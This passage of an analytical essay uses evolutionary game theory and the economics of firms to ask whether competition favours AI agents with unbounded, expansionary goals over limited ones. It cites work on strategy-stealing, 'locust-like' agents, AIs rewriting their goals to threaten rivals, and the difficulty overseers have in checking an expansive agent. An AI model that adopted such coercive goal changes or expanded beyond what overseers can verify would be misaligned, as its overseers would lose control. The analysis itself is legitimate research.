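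The dispute also depends on what counts as the same individual. A runner who says "I would have finished if I had trained harder" is the same person in the actual and imagined histories because they share a past. An organism's actual history and an alternative history of selection split before the organism was born, so no shared part of its life links them. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, argues that both sides therefore need a theory of identity, although Sober's opponents had usually assumed that only Sober did.

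Birch is right about the test, but Sober's point still matters to anyone dealing with a particular AI system. If towns start to reward restraint, a hoarding system that is already running will not become restrained, though restrained systems may replace it. Training is different, because a developer who repeatedly adjusts one model to raise its score is doing something close to selection on a single system. The model has a continuous history, so it makes sense to say that it would have had a different goal if the developer had rewarded something else.

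Sober also distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, using a toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them happen to be green. The toy selects for small size, and the selection of green balls is a side effect. In the same way, if towns' choices favour systems that buy spare pumps, whatever goal led those systems to buy them will spread too, whether it is a fear of drought or a love of owning pumps. As long as both goals lead to the same purchases, a system's survival does not show which one it has.

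### When goals are hidden and when others can see them

Economists can model the evolution of goals separately from the evolution of behaviour. In these models, agents inherit their preferences, choose the actions they prefer, and multiply according to how much they earn, whether or not they want to earn. The survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) traces the approach to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. In Güth and Yaari's game, players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

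Whether others can see an agent's preferences makes a large difference. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Everyone in a large population cares only about earnings, so everyone defects. A few newcomers then arrive who value mutual cooperation at 7, although it still earns them only 2.

If nobody can see anyone's preferences, a newcomer with an unusual goal expects its partner to defect and defects too. It earns 1, like everyone else, so selection neither spreads nor removes the goal. When preferences are visible, newcomers can cooperate with each other and defect against the rest. If they make up 10% of the population, they earn 1.1 on average while the others earn 1.

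In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied both visible and hidden preferences. They found that when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random in a large population, agents in a stable population must act as if they cared only about their own earnings. Alger and Weibull prove a similar result for a wider class of games, in which selfish agents are stable against every type that would act differently in their place. The result does not rule out types that would act the same way for other reasons. So when preferences are hidden, selection affects goals only through what agents do.

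Selection can also favour aggression when agents can see each other's goals. In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 6, selfish agents each fight two-thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. An agent that everyone knows will always fight earns 4 from each selfish agent it meets, because the selfish agent's best reply is to retreat. Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull showed in 1995 that such fighters can coexist with selfish agents. With these payoffs, fighters make up about 77% (10/13) of the population, and all agents earn only about 0.15 on average.

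Expansion can work in the same way. Suppose two water systems share an aquifer, and a system that pumps x units while its neighbour pumps y earns

x(6 − x) − xy/2.

If both systems care only about their own earnings, each pumps 2.4 units and earns 5.76. If one of them also loses a point for every five points its neighbour earns, it pumps about 2.53. This spite raises its earnings only if the neighbour can see the goal and cuts back in response. In that case the neighbour pumps about 2.37 and the spiteful system earns 5.78. If the neighbour can't see the goal and keeps pumping 2.4, the spiteful system earns only about 5.75.

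Helmut Bester and Werner Güth introduced this type of model in 1998, and later work extended it to spite. If each agent's effort instead made the other's more productive, visible altruism would have the advantage, because it would encourage the other agent to contribute more. Aviad Heifetz and colleagues found in 2007 that when preferences are visible, some departure from pure self-interest gives an agent an advantage in almost every game of this kind. Such departures can survive even when others see preferences imperfectly.

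The outcome changes again if agents tend to meet their own kind. Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that selection then favours a goal that combines what the agent earns given the other's choice with what it would earn if the other made the same choice. The weight on the second part equals the chance that a rare type meets its own kind. The table shows the goals that selection favours in the aquifer example.

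| Conditions | Goal that selection favours | Units each system pumps | Earnings of each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals hidden, random meetings | Own earnings only | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| Goals visible, random meetings | Own earnings minus a fifth of the neighbour's | 2.5 | 5.63 |
| Goals hidden, rare types meet their own kind half the time | Half own earnings, half what it would earn if the neighbour pumped the same amount | 2.18 | 5.95 |

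Making an AI's goals visible therefore does not always encourage restraint. It would help agents that want to cooperate find each other, but it would also help an agent that genuinely prefers conflict scare others away.

### Copying the best methods

If agents with different goals all use the same methods, no goal has a selective advantage. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) develops this idea with an example in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and able to gain influence as effectively. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor.

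The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a similar strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that they can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might start a profitable company, and an AI working for humans could start the same kind of company and save the profits for them.

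Human values could remain competitive even if human workers lost out to machines, provided that the machines served those values. In 2025 Carlsmith compared this arrangement to hiring a guard to protect one's children, where the guard does the work but in service of the parents' values.

Some strategies work only for a large group. For example, a minority can't gain as much as a majority by doing business mostly with people who share its values. Christiano therefore expects that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not always the reverse.

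The assumption fits a bounded agent less well, because such an agent may have no use for more influence. Suppose a paperclip maker, an art lover and a tank agent start with equal resources. The paperclip maker reinvests everything and grows by 7% a period. The art lover postpones all its art and does the same. The tank agent already has its two pumps, so it stops growing. After 50 periods, the paperclip maker and the art lover each hold about 49% of the total, and the tank agent holds less than 2%. Selection has favoured paperclips and art equally, and both over a goal that a limited amount of resources can satisfy.

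The tank agent has a reason to copy the expanding agents' growth only if it cares about the water over a period long enough that they could threaten it. It would then expand as fast as they do while keeping its limited goal.

Christiano recognises a version of this problem, which arises because people want many things besides influence over the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1% of wealth in the future while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of that investment is about 9%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority might recover its lost share by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and let it grow, but if they also spend part of the returns every year, their share keeps falling.

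The art lover can keep its share only by postponing art, just as Bostrom's powers cut back on art and play to keep up with their rivals. It preserves its influence by copying the best methods, but it may never make any art unless the competition ends or it can protect what it has already gained.

### Deferring to a user

An AI that helps humans compete must plan as well as its rivals, but many people also want it to defer to its user. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that these aims conflict because users make mistakes and may not recognise the most valuable resources, so an AI that respects their short-term wishes will do worse than one that plans directly for the long term. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is gaining better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every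 move.

Christiano replied that the relevant wish is closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to the narrower "start a car company". If the user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful, an AI serving that wish would gather those resources too. The AI would use its own knowledge of what is valuable to pursue what the user would want after reflection.

Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano had earlier described AIs that serve much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that the AI was safe, and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrower systems were components for training, and that the AI people would actually use would be more capable.

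The reply shows how a deferential AI might compete, but it makes the AI harder to check. An overseer can easily verify that the tank agent bought only two pumps. If the agent buys 300 pumps, an insurance company and a stake in a mine, it is much harder to verify that it did so because the overseer would have approved after enough thought. The more freedom the agent needs to keep up with its rivals, the more safety depends on its judgement about what the overseer would want.

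Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true, but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then look for exceptions. A majority could also stop a minority from doing something harmful, rather than only copy it. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, accepted that people with 99% of the resources and working alignment methods would probably keep their lead, but wondered how they would reach that position. Shah worried most about cases where people fail to align AI systems and those systems gain most of the resources.

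### Races that one side does not want to stop

Carlsmith distinguished two ways in which competition can defeat good values. The first is a wasteful race, in which every side would prefer a slower race or none at all. In the second, some agents have an advantage because of their values, and they may have no reason to stop.

Suppose two agents are racing to settle 100 galaxies. An agent that burns 40% of the matter in each galaxy as fuel can travel faster. The agents care only about the matter they have left, measured in whole galaxies:

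| | Rival saves | Rival burns |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent saves** | 50 each | Agent 10, rival 54 |
| **Agent burns** | Agent 54, rival 10 | 30 each |

Each agent is better off burning, whatever its rival does. So both burn and end up with 30, although both would prefer the 50 they could have if they both saved. A paperclip maker and an art lover could agree to save if each could trust the other to keep the agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

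Carlsmith describes a "locust-like" agent that would refuse the agreement because it wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible as an end in itself. Suppose it scores a point for each galaxy's worth of matter it burns. It gets 20 points if both sides burn and none if both save, so an agreement to save gives it nothing. It may also enjoy building weapons, which would rule out an arms treaty.

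The paperclip maker can still copy the locust in this example, and would then settle half the galaxies and keep 30 galaxies' worth of matter. But if the fastest way to travel required burning galaxies completely, the paperclip maker could match the locust's speed only by destroying all the material it wanted for paperclips. Strategy-stealing fails when the most effective method uses up what the copying agent is competing for. Selection then favours the locust's goal, because no agent with another goal would be willing to behave like a locust.

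Nobody knows whether space travel works this way. Carlsmith reports that some people are confident that defence is easier than attack in space, and that burning more fuel would help little near the maximum possible speed. If so, a slower agent could keep the galaxies it had reached, even with locusts nearby. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be so sure. When a questioner after the talk pointed out that real agents would probably be only partly locust-like, Carlsmith replied that competition could still favour those that came closer to valuing growth itself.

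Carlsmith also lists other reasons why agents with good values might be unable to copy their rivals, several of which Christiano had discussed:

- They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when a rival would not.
- The most effective methods may involve suffering or tyranny, which they count as a serious cost and a rival does not.
- They may need to protect fragile humans, whom a rival can threaten.
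- They may spend resources making sure that their successors share their values.
- People may be easier to persuade of a rival's values than of theirs.
- They may stop to consider whether a strategy is wrong, while a rival goes ahead with something it would have rejected on reflection.

Bargaining can create another asymmetry. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents who hold the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat because they have far more to lose. But some of these disadvantages could affect both sides. Humans depend on ecosystems, and machines depend on complex infrastructure that a rival could attack.

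### Whether values can escape competition

Competition would stop favouring some values over others if an agent's success no longer depended on what it valued. The strategy-stealing assumption suggests that agents with enough foresight and self-control would all compete in the same way, so the initial distribution of values would determine the outcome. Hardworking agents outcompete pleasure-seeking ones today, but a pleasure-seeker that could postpone all its pleasures might do just as well.

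For this to work, agents also have to pass on their values reliably. An agent that wants to make art after a million years of growth must check that every successor still wants the same thing. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can skip this check. Suppose checking reduces growth from 7% to 6.9% a period. If the agents that skip it start with 1% of the resources, they will have half after about 4,900 periods, or about 40 years if a period is three days.

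If 1% of a careless agent's resources pass each period to successors with other values, the resources devoted to its original goal grow by only about 5.9%, less than the careful agent's 6.9%. But if those successors are also careless, the resources held by careless agents as a group still grow by 7%. Selection could therefore spread indifference to what successors value, even while the resources devoted to each careless agent's goal grew more slowly than the careful agent's.

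AI systems might avoid this problem if checking took almost no effort. A system with a separate component that specified its goal could keep that component unchanged while it improved its planning and knowledge. Today's large models have no such component that developers can copy into a new design, and even an unchanged component might lead to different behaviour if the rest of the system represented the world differently. Exact digital copies are easier to make, but an agent that only copied itself could fall behind rivals that kept redesigning themselves.

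If checking continues to take a lot of resources, values will remain subject to competition. An AI devoted to human values would then find it hard to stay both faithful to those values and competitive through many redesigns, as would an AI devoted to paperclips. Continued competition makes good values harder to preserve, but it also makes it less likely that one arbitrary goal will control the future.

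### Agents that change their own goals

An agent can also deliberately change its goal to affect its rivals. Omohundro argued that agents protect their goals, but allowed for exceptions when others can see the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop that idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They expect an AI to change its goal only if the change will better serve its old goal. In most cases, this also requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goal.

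An agent might need to actually adopt a new goal rather than merely act as if it had one. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly gives itself an enormous penalty for accepting less than $80 will probably get $80, while one that only says it will refuse may not be believed. But if both agents adopt the same penalty, neither gets anything.

The tank agent could face a similar choice. In the contest over the well, it and its rival each spend 25 points, and each can expect to gain 25. If the agent visibly made itself want to ruin anyone who attacked the well, even if it lost a lot by doing so, the rival might stay away, and the agent could then expect nearly 100 points. Its goal of keeping the tank full would have given it a reason to adopt a second goal that a full tank would not satisfy.

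Miller and colleagues think that intense competition could leave an AI with very little of its original goal. They imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where any AI that falls slightly behind dies and the AIs cannot agree to limit the competition. If potential allies prefer an AI that devotes 51% of its concern to staying loyal to them over one that devotes 50%, every AI has a reason to raise its share. The share keeps rising until almost nothing remains for paperclips or anything else the AIs originally wanted. An agreement to cap the share at, say, 60% would leave each AI 40% for its own purposes, but each would be tempted to exceed the cap in a way that only one valuable ally could see.

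Selection wouldn't necessarily leave every AI with the same goal. Aggressive and passive AIs might coexist, as hawks and doves can in game theory. Alliances might also preserve the original goals. If a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker agree to care equally about both products, the paperclip maker will care less about paperclips, but the thumbtack maker will now care about them too.

A series of reasonable changes to an agent's goal can still end badly by the standard of its original goal. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the paperclip maker and its ally meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked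 like an improvement by the goal it had at the time. It could have protected itself by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that its original goal would reject. But its ally might then have trusted it less, because part of it would still have been serving the old goal.

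## What firms show about growth, goals and competition

Economists have long studied companies as agents that expand among rivals. A company's owners, managers and investors can want different things, and public records show which companies grew and which failed. All three explanations of expansion appear in this research. Managers may want a larger company for its own sake, companies that accumulate more may last longer, and an owner with no interest in size may still expand because of a competitor.

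### Managers who want a larger company

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose argued that a firm has a reason to expand whenever its managers have time to spare. Suppose ten managers build a second factory, which needs only four of them once it is running. The other six are already on the payroll and now know how to build factories, so the firm can build a third factory for less than a newcomer could. The firm would have this reason to expand even if it had no rivals.

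Penrose thought that the need for managers also limits how fast a firm can grow, though not how large it can become. New managers take time to learn how the firm works, and experienced ones have to teach them, so a firm that hires too many at once runs badly.

William Baumol proposed in 1958 that managers often care more about sales than about profit. In his model, they maximise revenue while earning enough profit to keep shareholders content. Suppose a firm has no competitors, each unit costs $10 to make, and it can sell q units at a price of 40 − q dollars. Its profit, q(30 − q), is highest at 15 units, where it is $225. Its revenue, q(40 − q), is highest at 20 units, where profit is only $200. If the shareholders insist on a profit of at least $216, a manager who wants to maximise revenue will sell 18 units.

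Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964), also assumed that managers want growth, but gave them a different reason to restrain it. If a firm with assets worth $100 million spends so heavily on expansion that its shares are worth only $80 million, a buyer can get the assets at a discount and dismiss the managers. So managers expand the firm as fast as they can without attracting a takeover. Neither Baumol nor Marris described a size at which managers would be satisfied. In both models, shareholders or buyers limit growth, and only if they are paying attention.

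### How far markets select for profit

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market can select profitable firms even if their owners make decisions at random. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had chosen blindly, when only one road had petrol stations. Anyone who knew where the stations were could predict which road the travellers would still be using later. Firms likewise survive by making a profit, whatever their owners intended. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, so the survivors' decisions may be far from the best possible.

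In 1953 Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists can reasonably assume firms maximise expected returns. He argued that firms that happen to act as if they were maximising their returns will gain resources and expand, while the others will lose resources. His claim is about what firms do, and it would hold even if their owners set prices by habit.

Sidney Winter raised several objections from 1964 onwards, some of them later with Richard Nelson. A firm that did well by luck last year is no more likely to do well this year unless it keeps following the same rule. The rule won't spread if the owner spends the profits instead of reinvesting them. A rule that works at today's prices may also stop working once the firms using it grow enough to change those prices. In Lewontin's terms, Winter was asking whether firms' habits are heritable and whether they consistently affect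 fitness. Nelson and Winter assume heritability in their own models, where firms start with decision rules and follow them.

Even where selection works well, it may not favour the firm that earns as much as it can. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can improve its chance of survival by being spiteful, which means giving up some profit to reduce a rival's profit by more. Suppose two firms share the market in the earlier example, and the price is now $40 minus $1 for each unit they make between them. If each makes 10 units, the price is $20 and each earns $100. If one raises its output to 12 and the other stays at 10, the price falls to $18, and the larger firm earns $96 while the smaller one earns $80. The larger firm has given up $4 but its rival has lost $20, so the larger firm survives if the market eliminates whichever earns less. In a market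 with hundreds of firms, two more units would hardly change the price, so they would barely reduce rivals' profits.

### Why paying owners the most leads to failure

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. They define profit as the total a firm can expect to pay out before it fails, with later payments discounted. They don't use total earnings because every payment brings bankruptcy closer. A firm that maximised its total earnings would therefore never pay anything out, and its owners would get no return.

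The firm in the model starts with some capital, makes random gains and losses, and fails if its capital reaches zero. Each extra dollar it keeps makes failure less likely, but by less than the dollar before. Above a certain level of capital, b*, a dollar is worth more to the owners if the firm pays it out than if the firm keeps it. The best policy for the owners is therefore to pay out nothing while capital is below b* and to pay out any capital in excess of b*.

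Under this policy, the firm is certain to fail eventually. Its capital never rises above b*, and each time it drops below that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will use up all the capital before it returns to b*. If that chance were 1%, the firm would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 such drops and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

When the firm has no choice about how much risk to take, Dutta and Radner's equations give the level exactly. If its earnings have mean m and variance s per year and the owners discount at rate r, then

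b* = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ),

where θ and −λ are the positive and negative solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the discount rate is 5%. Then b* is about $84 million. A firm that starts with that much capital and follows the policy will last about 121 years on average.

A firm that pays out a steady amount w each year, less than its average earnings, has a chance of surviving forever. If it starts with capital y, that chance is

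1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

With the same earnings and $84 million of starting capital, the choices look like this:

| Payout policy | Chance of never failing | Value of the payouts to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | $0 |
| $5 million a year | 88% | $94 million |
| $8 million a year | 57% | $134 million |
| $10 million a year | 0% | $147 million |
| Everything above $84 million | 0% | $200 million |

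The firms that survive forever do so by accumulating capital without limit. If a firm's capital cannot rise above some ceiling and it always faces some risk, a long run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A bounded AI agent that never let its reserves exceed a fixed amount would have the same weakness if running out of money permanently ended its contract. But the weakness may hardly matter when the average life is 121 years.

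When the manager can also choose among risks, the policy that maximises payouts is cautious near bankruptcy. The firm takes on more risk as its capital grows, and at b* it picks the option with the highest average earnings. It still fails eventually, because Dutta and Radner assume that no riskless option is available.

Investors will put money into a firm that doesn't maximise payouts, as long as it offers the market rate of return. The most productive firms can offer more than that. Suppose a firm can turn each dollar invested into payouts worth $1.50, while the market return on a dollar is $1.20. It can satisfy its investors with 80% of those payouts and keep the rest as protection against losses. Only firms that can barely match the market return have to maximise payouts.

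Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter at regular intervals. The number of payout maximisers levels off, because they fail about as fast as new ones arrive, while the number of firms that never fail keeps rising. Maximisers eventually become a negligible fraction of all firms, but this could take a very long time. If ten maximisers a year start with $84 million each, their number settles at around 1,210. If only one new firm a year never fails, such firms need about 1,210 years to match that number.

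The argument is also about the number of firms, not their share of the wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Takeovers could weaken the result further, because a firm that piles up unused capital is an attractive target.

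Friedman's argument holds if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then have no reason to put money into a firm that paid out less than the maximum. Any delay in copying leaves some firms with better opportunities than the rest, which lets them pursue aims other than maximising profit.

### Investors who keep their share of wealth

In Lawrence Blume and David Easley's 1992 model, investors make risky investments and nobody goes bankrupt, so selection works through shares of total wealth. As Dutta and Radner describe the model, the investment rule most likely to succeed need not maximise the investor's own utility.

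Suppose an investor can bet any fraction of their wealth each period on an asset that triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half. Betting half their wealth each time gives an expected return of 25% a period, but a win doubles their wealth and a loss halves it, so over many periods their wealth typically doesn't grow. Betting a quarter gives an expected return of only 12.5%, but a win multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, so after 50 wins and 50 losses they have about 361 times what they started with. Betting a tenth would leave them with about 47 times what they started with.

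Betting a quarter maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Blume and Easley found that among investors who save at the same rate, those who follow this rule end up with almost all the wealth. An investor who correctly maximises some other utility function can lose almost their entire share. Keeping money invested protects Dutta and Radner's firms, but it isn't enough here, because the bold investor reinvests everything and still falls behind.

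In 2006 Blume and Easley showed that attitudes to risk matter much less if investors can trade on every possible event. Among equally patient investors, those with the most accurate beliefs then keep their share, whether they are timid or bold. If their beliefs are equally accurate, the more patient investors gain share. For example, if two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one spends 1% of their wealth each period and the other 2%, the first will hold 73% of their combined wealth after 100 periods. Bostrom's powers that spend on art and play would lose share in the same way.

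### Paying a manager to sell more

An owner who cares only about profit may still want a manager who cares about sales. John Vickers showed this in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) developed the idea. Baumol had suggested that managers want sales. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* points out that Fershtman and Judd asked what incentives owners would offer managers.

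In the spite example, the price is $40 minus the two firms' combined output, and each unit costs $10 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces half of what is left when the other's output is subtracted from 30. Each ends up producing 10 units and earning $100.

Now suppose firm 1's owner also pays the manager a bonus for each unit sold, and firm 2 can see the contract. The bonus costs the owner nothing overall, because the owner can cut the manager's salary by the same amount. If the bonuses in the two firms are b₁ and b₂, firm 1 makes

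(30 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3

units. Its own bonus raises its output, and its rival's bonus lowers it. Firm 1's owner earns

(30 + 2b₁ − b₂)(30 − b₁ − b₂)/9,

which is highest when b₁ = (30 − b₂)/4.

If firm 2 pays no bonus, firm 1's best bonus is $7.50. Firm 1 then makes 15 units, and firm 2 cuts back to 7.5 because it knows firm 1's manager will sell aggressively. Firm 1's owner earns $112.50 instead of $100. But firm 2's owner can do the same, and the only bonuses that are best responses to each other are $6 each. Each firm then makes 12 units, the price falls to $16 and each owner earns $72.

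| | Rival pays no bonus | Rival pays a $6 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner pays no bonus** | $100 each | Owner $64, rival $112 |
| **Owner pays a $6 bonus** | Owner $112, rival $64 | $72 each |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whether or not the other does, although both would earn more if neither paid it. Output per firm is 20% higher than if the managers maximised profit, and neither owner wanted the extra output for its own sake.

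A monopolist gains nothing from this bonus. Without it, the monopoly makes 15 units and earns $225. With a $6 bonus, the manager makes 18 units and the owner earns $216, the same as the firm earned when Baumol's manager pursued revenue. Profit falls because there is no rival to cut back in response. The bonus is worth paying only when a rival sees it and produces less as a result.

The result also depends on the rival seeing the contract and believing it will last. If firm 2 can't see the bonus and goes on making 10 units, a $6 bonus leads firm 1's manager to make 13, and the firm's owner earns only $91. The same condition applied to the spiteful water systems. Fershtman and Judd add that owners stay closer to rewarding profit alone when they are unsure what their costs will be, and move further from it when the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together.

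Competition over prices reverses the result. Suppose two firms produce slightly different products at no cost, and each sells 33 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both managers maximise profit, each charges $11, sells 22 units and earns $242. But each owner can do better by deducting $1.50 from the manager's pay for every unit sold. The managers then charge $12 and sell 21 units each, and each owner earns $252. A manager penalised for each sale charges more, which encourages the rival to charge more too. Sklivas describes the outcome as closer to collusion than that of ordinary price competition.

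Rivalry can give an owner a reason to make an agent more or less expansionary, depending on how competitors react. It could therefore affect whether an AI with limited goals would keep them. An owner might have been content with a small firm and a limited agent, but a rival's arrival could make it profitable to give the agent more expansionary goals.

It also complicates the test of removing an agent's rivals. A manager with a $6 bonus whose rival leaves the market will make 18 units, three more than the owner would like, until the owner notices and rewrites the contract.

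### Founders who never meant to grow

Many firms never try to get large. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used a survey that screened 31,845 Americans and found 1,214 who were starting a business. Interviewers asked them in 2006 whether they wanted the business to be as large as possible, or a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees.

| | All 1,214 founders | 602 with revenue in 2006 | 162 with revenue in 2010 |
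|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to be as large as possible | 24.3% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Median number of employees expected after five years | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Said many businesses already offered the same thing to the same customers | 35.7% | 43.3% | 39.6% |

The first two rows report what founders said in 2006, including those whose businesses were still earning revenue in 2010. The share who wanted to be large was only four percentage points higher among these survivors than among all founders, and with 162 survivors a difference of that size could easily be chance. Strong selection for ambition should have produced a much larger difference, although four years is a short time for selection to act. Still, most survivors had never wanted to be large, and about two in five described a market full of similar businesses.

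The founders' reasons for starting a business help explain this. Just over half mentioned benefits other than money, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, while 34% mentioned income and 41% mentioned a good business idea or a new product (they could give two reasons). Founders with motives other than a new idea were less likely to want growth and less likely to achieve it.

Few surviving businesses grow much. In a 2003 survey of American firms with fewer than 20 employees, only 21% had more employees than three years earlier, while 66% had the same number and 13% had fewer. Hurst and Pugsley also followed 2,617 firms that started in 2004 and survived through 2008. About 42% added staff, but only 10.8% added more than five people and 3.6% more than ten.

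Whether a firm grows depends on its industry as well as its owner. About two-thirds of small firms are in 40 of 294 industries, mostly ones with local customers and standard services, such as plumbing, dentistry, law and restaurants. A plumbing firm that doubles in size may not be able to fix a pipe any more cheaply. An owner in such a trade who wants only limited growth loses little, since growing further would bring few advantages over rivals.

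Small firms account for a much smaller share of employment than of firms, especially among older firms. In 2005, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 92% of firms up to ten years old and had 45% of that group's employment. Among firms between ten and 25 years old, they made up 86% of firms and had 25% of employment. These are different firms, so the figures don't follow one generation as it ages. But they fit a process in which a few firms expand and take most of the jobs while the great majority stay small and remain in business. John Haltiwanger, commenting on Hurst and Pugsley's work, stressed the role of the few that expand. Retail, for example, consists largely of small shopkeepers and giant chains, and a small number of firms created almost all of its new jobs.

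Modest firms may also stay common because people keep starting new ones, regardless of how well the existing ones compete. When a plumber retires, the business often closes, and somebody else who wants to be their own boss starts another. Repeated mutation can similarly keep a trait in a population even if it gives no advantage. The survival of small businesses is therefore weak evidence that firms with limited goals could persist under competition if people stopped starting new ones.

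Markets also reward strong demand, not just efficiency. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Most earlier work measured productivity by revenue, which combines the two. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker and sells them at $2 each, while another makes 80 and sells them at $3. The first is more efficient, but it brings in $200 per worker while the second brings in $240. Foster and colleagues found that efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue-based measures understate their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand each help a producer survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects.

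A bakery can therefore last because its costs are low or because customers love its bread, even if its owner doesn't want to expand. Friedman's argument depends on selection acting on profit, and this evidence is broadly consistent with that. But the evidence doesn't show whether the surviving producers earned as much as they could have, or what their owners were aiming for.

### OpenAI's profit cap

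OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors but capped their returns. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it had estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work that people do) would take about $10 billion, more than it could raise in donations. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

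The cap limited what investors could receive, but not how large OpenAI could become, how much computing power it could buy or how much profit it could make. The nonprofit's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is also unbounded, because more resources could almost always help with it.

In *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (May 2025), OpenAI announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but "doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". The company would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders' interests. Altman noted that Anthropic and xAI had the same structure. The nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder.

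Altman's sentence can mean two things. OpenAI may have thought that the cap no longer served much purpose, because a cap matters most if one company might end up with much of the world's wealth, and competition makes that less likely. Or the cap may have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money than for rivals without one. Altman didn't say which he meant, but the second reading fits OpenAI's statement a few months earlier that it wanted to raise capital on "conventional terms like others in this space", quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*.

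On that reading, OpenAI removed the cap in response to rivals, since it said the cap would have suited a world with one dominant effort. But it gave another reason too. Altman wrote that people wanted far more AI than the company could supply, and that meeting the demand would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. A company with no rivals might also have wanted that money. Investors added pressure, since some could reportedly demand tens of billions of dollars back if OpenAI did not restructure by certain dates. This resembles the financing stage of Dutta and Radner's model, where a firm can pursue other aims only while it offers investors the return they could get elsewhere.

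A company's public letter about its own restructuring doesn't prove its motives, and a single case can't show how often rivals have this effect. OpenAI also dropped its profit cap but kept the nonprofit in control, at least partly because public officials were involved. Altman's letter says that OpenAI decided to keep that control in place after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's board members.

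### How AI lineages differ from firms

Firms are hard to copy because a competitor can imitate a firm's products and hire its staff but can't duplicate the habits and relationships that made it successful. Anyone with access to an AI model can copy it by doing little more than copying a file. This brings AI closer to Dutta and Radner's exception, in which anyone can replicate the most productive firm at once and investors stop tolerating any other aim. For example, a town would have little reason to keep a water system with unusual goals if it could immediately install a perfect copy of the best one.

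However, the exception applies only if rivals can copy everything that makes the leader productive. An AI system also depends on computing power, data and customers, which are harder to copy, and most developers don't share their best models with competitors. As long as these differences last, some developers can pursue aims other than the highest return and still survive.

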